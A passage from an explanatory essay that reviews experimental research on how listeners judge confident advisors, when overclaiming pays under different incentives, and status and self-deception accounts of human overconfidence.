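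Listeners can also discount confidence before they hear of any error. Lebensfeld describes experiments in which people learned that a witness had seen a crime under poor conditions, for example in bad light, from far away or while drunk. This reduced their belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, so that they believed the two about equally. Lebensfeld then tested whether people were judging the confident witness to be badly calibrated. People again penalised unwarranted confidence, but why they do so is less clear. The results didn't support the calibration explanation, possibly because the attempt to change participants' views of the witness's calibration had failed.

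### Guessing strangers' weights

Jurors in these experiments read about the error even if they would not have looked for it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) gave people their own task, paid them for accuracy and varied how easily they could find out about an advisor's mistakes.

In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. They divided 100% of their confidence among fourteen ten-pound bands from 90 to 230 pounds. An advisor then named one band and said how confident he was in it, and the participant could revise the estimate. The researchers told participants that the advisor had seen a photograph of the stranger's whole body. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

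Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two advisors were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other two were wrong about all five, by two to four bands. In each pair, one advisor was 95% confident on average and the other 30%. Participants learned the stranger's true weight after each of the first five photographs. For the remaining five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants got no feedback.

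At the end, participants rated the advisor on qualities such as competence, reliability and trustworthiness. Sah and colleagues averaged the ratings into a credibility score. They later repeated the procedure with other participants, using only the first five photographs.

| Advisor | Credibility, Study 1 | Credibility, Study 2 with free feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
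| Right and unconfident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Wrong and unconfident | 2.84 | 2.98 |

Accuracy made the biggest difference. Confidence lowered inaccurate advisors' scores by about 0.6 points in both studies. It raised accurate advisors' scores by 0.33 points in the first study and by 0.14 in the second, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

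Participants hardly minded when an advisor was right but unconfident. This advisor was almost certainly underconfident, since someone with a 30% chance of being right each time would get five in a row about once in 400 attempts. If listeners cared only about calibration, they would have judged the advisor more harshly. Pozzi and Mazzarella's unconfident witness likewise lost no credibility when he turned out to be right. People seem to object to exaggeration much more than to excessive modesty, perhaps because a modest advisor who is right has done them little harm.

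In the first study, participants thought less of an advisor who had been confidently wrong than of one who had been hesitantly wrong, but there was no clear sign that they followed his advice less. The weight of advice averaged 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence had no detectable effect on it in either case. Sah and colleagues suggest that the behavioural measure may have been less reliable than the ratings, or that ratings capture conscious opinions while behaviour also reflects influences people don't notice. The witness experiments can't settle this, because they relied on what people said about the witnesses.

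In the second study, 131 of the 377 participants received no feedback. They couldn't tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones and gave both the same average rating for accuracy. They rated confident advisors 3.54 for credibility and unconfident ones 3.20. The gap in influence was much larger, with a weight of advice of 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for unconfident ones. A weight of 0.93 means participants adopted the confident advisor's estimate almost entirely, even though half of the confident advisors were wrong every time.

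These participants didn't presume calibration completely, at least in their ratings. If they had fully believed an advisor who claimed 95% confidence, they should have found him nearly as credible as one they had watched get everything right. But the confident and accurate advisor scored 3.54 for credibility without feedback and 4.41 with it. Participants still relied on his advice about equally in the two groups, giving it a weight of 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it.

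### Confidence makes people check less

Before each of the five photographs, the other 126 participants in the second study could choose to spend one lottery ticket to learn afterwards how accurate the advisor had been. That was expensive, since a participant could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The feedback also came too late to improve the estimate for that photograph, so it could only help with later ones.

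Participants bought a check on their advisor about 22% of the time. Those with an unconfident advisor bought 1.58 checks on average, compared with 0.63 for those with a confident advisor. Of the participants with an unconfident advisor, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Whether the advisor was right made no difference to how often people checked.

Listeners who presume that an advisor is calibrated have a reason to check confident advice less often. If he is 95% sure, a check will probably just confirm that he is right, so it seems hardly worth doing. A check would tell them more if he were only 30% sure. But this reasoning assumes that his confidence matches his accuracy, which is what a check would test. The presumption of calibration is meant to last only until evidence replaces it, yet it makes listeners less likely to look for that evidence.

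Participants were less likely to check confident advisors but relied on them more, so an error they failed to catch would do them more harm. In this group, the weight of advice was 0.77 for confident advisors and 0.54 for unconfident ones. Exaggerating confidence also gives an advisor some protection from being found out, as long as finding out takes effort.

Confidence increased an advisor's influence mainly among people who never bought feedback. They gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42, while people who bought feedback at least once gave the two almost identical weights (0.67 and 0.68). This fits the idea that checking protects people from being swayed by a confident manner, but doesn't prove it, because participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been less impressed by confidence in the first place.

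Using feedback takes attention, even when the feedback is readily available. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney, Small and colleagues, 2011) compared how adults and children aged five and six judge witnesses. Both groups considered accuracy and confidence, but only the adults considered how well the two matched. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later paper on preschoolers, the adults stopped doing this when they were under extra mental load. Like the children, they then relied on the witness who had been confident throughout, including when wrong. A busy client may likewise know how an advisor's past claims turned out and still judge him by how confident he seems.

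### Confidence in words and in manner

In the research discussed so far, clear feedback hurt overconfident people's reputations, but it did not in the three studies that Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. Some of these studies measured the overconfidence that people showed naturally in groups, and others had people act confidently through posture and tone of voice. Confident people at first gained higher status. Even after participants received clear, objective information about everyone's performance, they did not give overconfident people lower status than those who had judged their own abilities accurately.

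Moore and Anderson later joined Tenney to work out why their results differed from hers. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, while the people in the status studies had mostly conveyed it through their manner. They ran five experiments in which participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisors. Depending on the condition, each person expressed confidence or caution either in words or nonverbally. They counted volume and speed of speech as nonverbal.

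Participants at first preferred the confident person to the cautious one, whether he expressed his confidence in words or through his manner. They then learned how both had performed. If the confident person had expressed his confidence in words and then performed poorly, participants came to prefer the cautious one, but they still preferred the confident one if he had expressed it through his manner.

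Tenney and colleagues explain the difference by *plausible deniability*, the ability to credibly deny having made a claim. If a colleague says "I'm 95% sure we'll win this contract", everyone can compare that claim with the result. If he speaks loudly and interrupts people, it is hard to tell whether he was 60% or 95% sure, or even what he was sure of, and he may just have been in a good mood. Words are also easier to repeat. A manager can quote the colleague's prediction to someone who missed the meeting, but would struggle to convey his tone and posture.

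Tenney and colleagues found that nonverbal confidence lost its advantage and became a liability when it clearly referred to the performance itself. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a confident manner is so attractive that no failure can spoil it. A vigorous nod in answer to "Are you sure this will work?" is about as hard to take back as a yes. Words can also be noncommittal. A broker who says a share "could really go places" raises a client's hopes without predicting anything.

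An overconfident person therefore suffers when listeners can compare what happened with what the person claimed would happen. Kennedy and colleagues' participants had good information about what happened but much less about what had been claimed, because nobody had stated a figure that the results could contradict.

### When the evidence disagrees

Tenney and colleagues varied how people expressed confidence within the same set of experiments, so there is good reason to think that the way people express confidence can determine whether exposure hurts them. This may not fully explain Kennedy and colleagues' results. Their studies concerned people's general opinion of their own ability and measured status in a group, while the witness studies concerned particular statements and measured credibility. Someone can remain influential in a group because he is energetic or good company, even after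 the others have stopped believing his predictions.

Experiments with explicit numbers have also produced conflicting results, which deniability can't explain. The students in Price and Stone's study and the participants in Zonca and colleagues' study all saw how the advice turned out, yet they still favoured the more confident advisors. But in Sah and colleagues' study, free feedback removed any clear effect of confidence on influence.

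Sah and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with Price and Stone's results. The students in that study made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they had less reason to pay attention. The two financial advisors also picked the same direction for every stock, and the overconfident one was about 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate advisor gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%, and when the stock rose the 80% forecast looked better. Both advisors were on the right side 18 times out of 24, so the overconfident one looked better three quarters of the time. A student would have had to weigh those small wins against fewer but more serious misses.

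Listeners are probably also more likely to notice a large exaggeration than a small one. Sah and colleagues' confident but inaccurate advisor claimed to be 95% sure and was wrong five times in a row. A calibrated advisor with that confidence would get all five wrong about once in three million such runs, so listeners don't need statistics to see the problem. An advisor who claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap similar to the one in Zonca and colleagues' experiment, will make about three errors in ten claims. A calibrated advisor with 90% confidence would make at least three about 7% of the time, so even a client who kept score, which most don't, could blame bad luck.

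These differences in design explain much of the conflict, though no experiment has varied all of them together. In all of the studies, how listeners treat a confident advisor depends on how likely they are to learn that he was wrong, and how soon and how clearly they learn it.

How likely an advisor's errors are to come to light depends partly on the subject and partly on the advisor. Match results test a football tipster's predictions every weekend, but a patient who recovers may never know if the treatment was necessary. When checking advice takes money or effort, the advisor's confidence makes listeners less likely to do it.

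There is less evidence on how timing affects the penalty for overconfidence. Sah and colleagues' participants could find out about an error straight after giving their estimate, and the mock jurors read about it in the same session. A client who learns after ten years that their pension advice was wrong has already paid the fees and may have forgotten whether the advisor said "probably" or "definitely". Delay should therefore weaken the penalty, but this is an inference from how the penalty works, not a finding from an experiment that varied the delay.

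An advisor's error is clear to a listener only when the claim and the outcome are both definite and the advisor has no plausible excuse. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters, whose record is easy to check. Errors by political candidates and management consultants are harder to detect, because their predictions are often vague, depend on many conditions and can't be checked for a long time.

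## When overclaiming pays an advisor

An advisor who exaggerates gains trust as soon as he speaks and loses it only later, if the listener learns that he was wrong. Whether exaggerating benefits him depends on how clients or employers reward him, and especially on whether they reward confidence before they know if it was justified.

### Paying for accuracy and paying for approval

Some payment rules make honesty the best policy. Suppose an advisor is right with probability p, states confidence c and loses money in proportion to his Brier score, the squared gap between his stated confidence and the outcome. He loses (1 − c)² when he is right and c² when he is wrong, so his average loss is

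p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The advisor can't affect p(1 − p), and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p, so he does best by stating exactly how likely he is to be right. This remains true even if his client checks only one claim in ten, as long as he is neither penalized nor rewarded for unchecked claims. Less frequent checking shrinks his expected loss by the same proportion whatever confidence he states.

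Clients seldom pay like this. They tend to hire or praise an advisor when they hear the claim, and to penalise him if they later catch a mistake. An invented rule, which doesn't come from any study, shows what difference this makes. Let the advisor's approval equal his stated confidence c, minus a penalty of kc² if he is wrong and the client finds out. The client discovers an error with probability d, and k sets how harsh the penalty is. The advisor's expected approval is

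c − dk(1 − p)c²

Its slope, 1 − 2dk(1 − p)c, reaches zero at

c* = 1 ÷ (2dk(1 − p))

This is his best claim unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case his best claim is certainty. The table uses k = 2.38.

| Chance the advisor is right | Best claim if the client discovers every error | If she discovers 80% | If she discovers 70% | If she discovers 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42% | 53% | 60% | 84% |
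| 70% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With this penalty, an advisor who is right 70% of the time will be honest if the client discovers every error, but he does best to claim certainty once the client misses three errors in ten. No single penalty of this form makes every advisor honest. The same penalty makes an advisor who is right half the time claim too little when the client discovers every error, while one who is right 90% of the time always claims certainty. Raising k to 5.56 would make the 90% advisor honest under full discovery, but the 70% advisor would then claim only 30%.

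This rule rewards confidence whether or not the claim is right, so an extra point of confidence raises a guesser's reward as much as an expert's. Under the Brier score, extra confidence helps an advisor only when he is right, and the expert is right more often. The invented rule also treats d as fixed, but Sah and colleagues' participants checked confident advisors less often than unconfident ones. If exaggeration lowers the chance of discovery, its reward is even larger than the table shows.

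### Selling advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied people who had to sell their advice. In one experiment the advisors competed with other sellers, and in another each advisor was paired with a customer. The advisors were overconfident in both experiments, which helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition had this effect even when some advisors were better than others.

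Two accounts from 2009 give more detail about what appear to be the same experiments. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a New Scientist report, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, explains that advisers spread percentages over ranges of weights, and that buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges before choosing an adviser. A buyer might see that one adviser had put 100% on a single range while another had split hers into 70%, 15% and 15%.

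The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisers' answers became more precise but not more accurate. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice, answers no longer became more precise over the rounds.

Feedback reduced the influence of confidence more in Sah and colleagues' experiment than in Moore's. Sah's participants dealt with one advisor and could judge him by his record. Moore's buyers had to choose among four advisors and could see exactly how their confidence compared before each purchase, which may have made confidence harder to ignore.

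Competition can reward exaggeration even when clients score forecasts properly. Suppose two forecasters see the same evidence, which gives a share a 70% chance of rising, and a client will hire the one with the better Brier score. If both say 70%, they tie, and each has an even chance of getting the job. If one says 100%, she wins whenever the share rises, so her chance goes up to 70%. Her rival then does best to say 100% too. Their chances are even again, but the client now has two worse forecasts. Lichtendahl and Winkler reached a similar conclusion in a 2007 theoretical paper. LeCompte summarises their argument as being that forecasters who want to outdo one another act rationally when they state extreme probabilities.

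In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2022) describe how politicians can get into a "confidence arms race", in which each candidate tries to sound surer than the others until voters can no longer use confidence to judge competence. A candidate who alone expressed less confidence would still look weak beside the rest.

Advisors can exaggerate even without rivals. Van Zant (2022), in *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)*, found that people giving advice were more overconfident than people making judgements in private, even after the recipients of the advice had punished them for it. The advisors claimed more than they privately believed when others would be judging their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent, so self-deception alone doesn't explain their overconfidence.

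Clients may not be able to stop overclaiming just by penalising it. Under the invented approval rule, a harsh enough penalty always lowers the advisor's best claim. But real advisors may not know how harsh the penalty is, or may care more about looking competent now than about losing trust later.

### Competing for a client's attention

An advisor's best tactic also depends on whether the client already listens to him. Bayarri and DeGroot worked out how advisors should report if clients reward confident claims that prove right and penalise confident claims that prove wrong. They found that an advisor should sound surer than the evidence warrants if the client ignores him and less sure if the client follows him, as Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) explain in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*. The ignored advisor has little influence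 to lose, while the favoured one mainly needs to avoid a conspicuous mistake.

To test whether people behave this way, Hertz and colleagues had two advisers compete for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. In each trial, the client first chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of each color gave the odds that the coin was in the urn of that color. The advisers then gave their advice on a ten-level scale from certainly black to certainly white. In three groups, the participant was one adviser and a computer controlled the rival and the client. In a fourth group, people played all three roles.

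The advisors were overconfident on average, and more so when the client ignored them. They exaggerated most when their recent record was better than their rival's but the client still preferred the rival. Being ignored made only a small difference, though. In the fitted model, the advisors' average bias towards overconfidence was 0.67, while the coefficient for being chosen was −0.07. About a third of the advisors became more confident when the client chose them, which is the opposite of what Bayarri and DeGroot recommend. People seem to have a strong general habit of overclaiming and adjust it only slightly to their position.

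Even a very confident advisor may fail to win a client over if he recommends the same thing as his rival. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, showed that he can do better by changing the recommendation itself. In their model, a client bets on black or white and divides her trust between two advisers. If adviser i has a share wᵢ of her trust and gave a probability of cᵢ to the colour that came up, his new share is

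wᵢcᵢ² ÷ (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

The client then follows whoever has the larger share.

Suppose the favoured adviser has 80% of the client's trust and honestly reports that the evidence gives white a 60% chance. If the ignored adviser also says 60%, their shares don't change. If he claims to be certain of white and white comes up, his share rises from 20% to 41%, which isn't enough to win the client. But if he says he is 90% sure of black and black comes up, his share rises to 56% and the client switches to him. He has a 40% chance of winning the client this way, and no chance in this round if he recommends white, however confident he sounds.

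Kurvers and colleagues then tested the tactic in seven studies with 802 participants, who acted as clients for 20 rounds and chose between two computer-controlled advisers. One adviser always reported the evidence honestly. The other did too, except when the client had chosen its rival and the evidence was weak. It then recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. This strategic adviser was no more likely to be right than the honest one.

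Clients increasingly chose the strategic adviser in six of the seven studies. The other study, with 45 participants, showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant. The tactic generally worked best when the evidence was weakest, because the lie then had a fair chance of coming true. It also worked on groups of five who voted anonymously and on pairs who discussed which adviser to follow.

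Clients were generally most likely to switch when they had just lost a bet and the other adviser had recommended the opposite colour. This is understandable, but when the evidence is barely better than a coin toss, clients can learn almost nothing from one lucky contradiction about who the better adviser is. The strategic adviser could win clients just by disagreeing with its rival at the right moments, without flattering them or sounding unusually sure.

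### When caution pays

Favoured advisors may have career reasons for caution too. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), a theoretical paper, points out that safe advice produces no evidence about an advisor's ability. This implies that his reputation won't change if he tells a client to leave her money in the bank. If he recommends a risky investment, clients will judge him by whether it succeeds, and they will interpret the result as they would for the average advisor who recommends such risks. An advisor who only just favours the investment is less likely to succeed than that average advisor, so he should expect his reputation to suffer.

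*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) predicts that experts with high reputations will make fewer risky recommendations, while those with low reputations may sometimes take more risk to stand out. This resembles the pattern in Kurvers and colleagues' model, but the paper does not test this prediction. Giving safe advice is also different from expressing doubt. An advisor can recommend the bank with complete confidence, perhaps more easily than any other option.

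Advisors who admit uncertainty can still be persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. After making a prediction, each participant saw an advisor's best guess, for instance that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Some participants also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

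In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result didn't depend on how good the advice was or whether participants knew the advisor's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may help people notice when their own guess is unreasonable, because the guess falls outside it.

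Moore's buyers, by contrast, preferred advisors who concentrated their percentages on fewer weights. They saw several advisors' percentages side by side and had to choose one before seeing any estimate. Gaertig and Simmons's participants saw one best guess, usually from a statistical model, and compared it with their own. An honest range may therefore work well for an advisor whose client is deciding whether to listen, but less well for one whose rival offers a narrower range.

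### Telling clients what they want to hear

Clients also care about what an advisor predicts. Moore and Bazerman cite an analysis in which the more optimistic candidate won nine out of ten US presidential elections. They caution that a candidate may be optimistic because he already has a better chance of winning, so the elections can't show whether optimism itself wins votes.

In *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) pitted confidence against good news. In their first experiment, 144 people imagined owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts to forecast sales. For some participants, the more confident analyst also had the better news. He was 80% certain that sales would grow by 5%, while the other was 76% certain of 1% growth. For the rest, the analyst who was 80% certain predicted 1% growth and the one who was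 76% certain predicted 5%.

In a second experiment, 133 other people took the analyst's role. They chose between two forecasting methods that gave these same results and said which one would make the client more likely to rehire them. A third experiment, with 462 people, included both roles and used a different forecast. The analyst gave either a 60% or an 80% chance of meeting the sales target and was either 60% or 80% certain of that figure. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 means no preference and higher numbers favour the more confident option.

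| Question | Confident forecast has the better news | Confident forecast has the worse news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom would you hire again? (clients, experiment 1) | 6.46 | 5.40 |
| Which would get you hired again? (forecasters, experiment 2) | 7.67 | 3.84 |
| Whom would you hire again? (clients, experiment 3) | 6.28 | 6.54 |
| Which would get you hired again? (forecasters, experiment 3) | 7.87 | 5.70 |

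When the more confident analyst had worse news, clients in the first experiment showed no preference for him, but clients in the third still preferred him. One reason may be that the gap in certainty was only 4 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the third. Stavrova and Evans also suggest that a difference in sales growth may have been easier to grasp than a difference in the chance of meeting a target.

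The forecasters expected good news to matter more than it did, and many were willing to act on that belief. In the second experiment, their preference for the more certain method fell from 7.66 to 4.60 when it gave the less welcome result. No real business or fee depended on these choices, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. But the mistake could leave the client with a less reliable forecast, and the advisor may gain nothing by giving it.

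Advisors can also please clients by agreeing with them. In *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and Pan, 2025), participants advised clients on whether the price of a property was too high or too low and how much to bet on it. They gave their advice once on their own and again after seeing the client's opinion. The clients were fictional, and the researchers programmed them to disagree in half of the cases where they gave an opinion. Participants moved their advice towards the client's view, even in a second study that paid them for accuracy.

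Some of this shift could be sensible, since another person's opinion is evidence, but Luo and colleagues attribute it to a wish for social acceptance. In two further studies, clients accepted or rejected each piece of advice. Advisors learned from these reactions and adjusted their advice to win acceptance, even when the client rarely accepted any of it.

Agreement doesn't always bring an advisor more business. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball from a jar in which six or seven of the ten balls were green. A computerised advisor, equally likely to be always right or right half the time, named a colour. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could then pay for another.

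With seven green balls, a perfect advisor says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. The chance that the advisor is perfect therefore rises from 50% to 58% after "green" and falls to 38% after "blue", so a rational client would pay for more advice only after "green". But participants' demand for advice didn't depend on which colour the advisor had named, and about half didn't change their opinion of the advisor's quality at all.

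Clients may reward agreement more when they have an opinion to defend, as few people do about the colour of a ball. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their existing beliefs about the best way to invest.

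## Evolutionary and status explanations of overconfidence

Some advisors knowingly exaggerate, but others believe their own inflated claims. This is harder to explain, because overestimating her abilities can harm an advisor as well as the people who rely on her. She may accept a job she can't do or start a fight she will lose. One explanation is that overconfidence also brings social benefits that outweigh the harm from these mistakes.

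This explanation combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Overconfident people gain socially today, for example by winning status, which is respect and influence within a group.
- People become overconfident because they want those gains.
- Natural selection favoured overconfidence in our ancestors because of such gains.

Each claim could be true without the next. Tall people may gain status, but wanting status does not make anyone taller. People who read well may also gain status, and some learn to read partly for that reason, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for reading.

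### Status in pairs and groups

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies that tested the first two claims. The studies focused mainly on overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than other people.

In the first study, 76 students in 38 pairs placed 15 US cities on a map. The researchers measured overconfidence as the difference between each student's rating of their own ability and the rating that their actual score would predict. Suppose students who place nine cities correctly typically rate themselves at 60 out of 100. One of them who rates himself at 75 would have an overconfidence score of +15, and one who rates himself at 50 would have a score of −10. Students with higher overconfidence scores had higher status in their pairs.

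This measure compares students with one another rather than with the truth, so if everyone with nine correct answers is overconfident, the typical student among them still scores zero. A map test with 15 cities is also only a rough guide to what someone knows. A student who knows a lot of geography but was unlucky with the cities on the test will look overconfident, and his partner may respect him for his actual knowledge.

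The next two studies found the same link between overconfidence and status. Together, the first three covered both short-lived and longer-lasting groups and included an experiment, which largely avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the researchers decide whose confidence to raise.

The fourth study examined how overconfidence becomes visible to others, using a lens analysis, which compares the behaviours that go with a trait with the behaviours observers use to judge people. Overconfident people talked more, sounded surer, offered more answers and seemed calm and relaxed, and others took this behaviour as a sign of competence. Most of this behaviour is hard to cite against someone who turns out to be wrong, which may partly explain why, in the later studies reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, overconfident people did not have lower status than accurate ones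 once everyone had seen their results.

Anderson and colleagues tested the second claim in their last two studies. In the fifth, people who wanted status more were more overconfident, but this could have been because people who think highly of themselves also think they deserve more status. In the sixth, the researchers strengthened participants' desire for status, which increased their overconfidence. The desire for status can therefore produce overconfidence, though it need not be the only cause. People may also overrate themselves because it feels good, which was the more traditional explanation.

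Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Murphy and colleagues that followed 894 high-school boys over two school years. Boys who were overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular over time. Since overconfidence predicted a later change in popularity, it is unlikely that popularity had simply made the boys overconfident. But sociable or physically bold boys might both overrate their sporting ability and make friends easily, and following the boys over time can't rule that out.

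### Choosing a leader

People who choose a leader often have to judge candidates from an interview or a speech, with little objective information about their ability. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the trump card*, studied whether this helps overconfident candidates. In a field study, human resources consultants assessed candidates for an advertised leadership job and were more likely to recommend hiring the overconfident ones.

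In a second study, participants gave a five-minute job talk to a panel of experts. Overconfidence protected participants from the stress of being judged, which improved their talks. This suggests that overconfident candidates benefit from believing in themselves, since someone who only pretends to be confident may still be visibly nervous. The panel wasn't entirely deceived, because the talks were better, although giving a good talk is only a small part of a leader's job.

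Ronay and colleagues then varied candidates' competence in an experiment. Confident candidates seemed to have more leadership potential, whether or not the evidence showed they were competent. The researchers also found that voters in the 2016 US primaries were swayed by how confident the candidates seemed, regardless of how competent they seemed.

These results differ from those of the witness experiments, in which a confident speaker could lose his advantage after a single error. One reason may be that people want different things from witnesses and leaders. A witness's confidence is useful only as evidence that his testimony is true, but a leader's may also encourage followers to work harder or stay calm, so a voter could prefer a confident candidate without thinking that he knows more. Ronay and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which a confident manner matches people's mental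 picture of a leader. In 1984, psychologists listed 59 attributes that people associate with leaders. Ronay and colleagues judge that nine of these, including being decisive, outspoken and persuasive, are related to confidence.

Their last study was a computer simulation of elections. When candidates adjusted to voters' preference for confidence, competent candidates became less likely to win.

Overconfident people can also rise without their confidence impressing anyone. Ronay and colleagues describe a model by Goel and Thakor in which the manager with the best results is promoted to chief executive. Overconfident managers underestimate the risks of their projects, so their results vary more, which gives them a better chance of coming top. Suppose nine managers choose safe projects that each return 5%, while a tenth chooses one that is equally likely to return 20% or lose 10%. Her average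 return is also 5%, but she has a 50% chance of coming top. In Goel and Thakor's model, a moderately overconfident chief executive raises the firm's value by investing where others would hold back, but a very overconfident one lowers it by investing too much.

A successful career therefore doesn't show that listeners rewarded the person's confidence. The consultants and voters in Ronay and colleagues' studies responded to the candidates themselves, but records of who became chief executive could reflect either process.

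### Believing one's own exaggeration

If a confident manner wins status, people could gain status by faking confidence. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops this idea and gives three advantages of believing one's own exaggeration. An example of such an exaggeration is a builder telling a client that he can finish a house by June when the evidence available to him points to September.

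A builder who promises to finish in June but knows he will need until September may hesitate or look nervous, and the client may notice. A builder who believes the June date has nothing to hide. Lying also takes mental effort, because the liar has to keep both dates in mind and make everything he says fit the false one. Finally, the client may be less angry in September with a builder who made an honest mistake than with one who lied. This fits the experiments in which people forgave a confident witness who had a good reason for misidentifying someone.

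Von Hippel and Trivers also have to explain how someone can be both deceiver and deceived. They suggest that different mental processes can hold different information, as when an unconscious memory conflicts with a conscious one. But self-deception needn't involve a hidden true belief. The builder might never have worked out a realistic date because he stopped calculating when he reached one he liked.

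The theory depends on liars having a disadvantage. In the experiment described earlier in which students could profit from a partner's mistake, partners followed persistent liars about as often as honest speakers. The liars knew they were lying and were persuasive anyway. But they told few lies, and only about the sizes of shapes, to people who had little other information. Self-deception could be more useful for persuading a suspicious friend who has known the speaker for years and has a lot to lose.

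Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, also ask why listeners believe sincere messages if self-deception is widespread, since a sincere speaker may then well be wrong. Part of the answer may be that the surer of two overconfident speakers is still usually the better informed, as in the experiments with shapes.

If everyone overstated their confidence by 15 percentage points, a listener who knew this could subtract 15 points, and nobody would gain an advantage by exaggerating. But a speaker who honestly reported being 70% sure would then seem only 55% sure. People could therefore keep exaggerating just to avoid being underestimated.

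### Testing whether persuasion changes belief

To test Von Hippel and Trivers's theory, an experimenter has to distinguish self-deception from bluffing. Soldà and colleagues did this by paying people for accurate estimates of their own performance. Someone who is only bluffing should then give an honest estimate, but someone who has deceived himself will still give one that is too high.

Their participants took a general-knowledge test of 30 questions, with 15 seconds for each. Half of them then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and what percentage of the other participants they had beaten. For each estimate, the most accurate tenth earned $2 and the rest of the more accurate half earned $1. The other half of the participants first wrote a short essay to persuade readers that they had done well. Five people who hadn't taken the test read each essay, guessed the writer's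 score and rated how convincing the essay was. The writers could earn similar bonuses for high ratings. Each half then did the other half's task, which they hadn't known about in advance.

The researchers also varied what participants could learn about their results before the first task. One group learned nothing, a second saw whether they had answered ten preselected questions correctly, and a third chose which ten questions to check.

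Participants who started with the persuasion task gave more confident estimates than those who started with the accuracy task, although the two groups had done about equally well on the test. When they could choose which answers to check, they tended to choose ones that gave them more favourable feedback. More confident participants were also better at convincing readers. Soldà and colleagues ran the full experiment online and then repeated some conditions in a laboratory, and the results agreed.

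The raised estimates might have another cause. These participants estimated their scores after writing an essay about how well they had done, so they may have convinced themselves they had done well while looking for arguments, or felt they should stay consistent with what they had written. Self-deception of this kind would be a side effect of persuading people, not preparation for it. The choice of feedback is better evidence of preparation because participants made it before they wrote anything.

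It is also hard to show that the extra confidence itself made the essays persuasive. Participants who did the accuracy task first had just committed to an honest estimate, which may have made them reluctant to boast in the essay, whatever they believed.

An experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) addresses both problems. As Soldà and colleagues describe it, participants tried to convince interviewers face to face that they had performed in the top half of their group. Only half of the participants knew about the interview when they privately stated how well they thought they had done, and they were more overconfident than the rest. They hadn't yet tried to persuade anyone, so expecting to do so was enough to raise their confidence.

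Participants then received feedback on their performance that was informative but sometimes wrong. Two people who had done equally well could receive different feedback by chance and go into the interview with different levels of confidence. Those whose confidence had risen were more persuasive. This is the best evidence that inflated self-belief, and not just real ability or an outgoing personality, makes people more convincing.

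Both experiments show that believing oneself to be better helps, but neither compared sincere overconfidence with a deliberate bluff of the same size, so a good actor might do just as well. Soldà and colleagues cite another experiment, by Charness and colleagues, in which participants were more likely to overstate their strengths when this could deter an opponent from entering a contest. The researchers found evidence that these participants may not have been fully aware of exaggerating, so a bluff and a sincere mistake may not always be clearly distinct.

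These experiments support the first two claims, because people changed their beliefs when they had something to gain, and the changed beliefs helped them. The experiments are weaker evidence about natural selection, because people could have evolved a tendency to become more confident before trying to persuade someone, or they could learn it from childhood on by noticing what works.

### Contests over a resource

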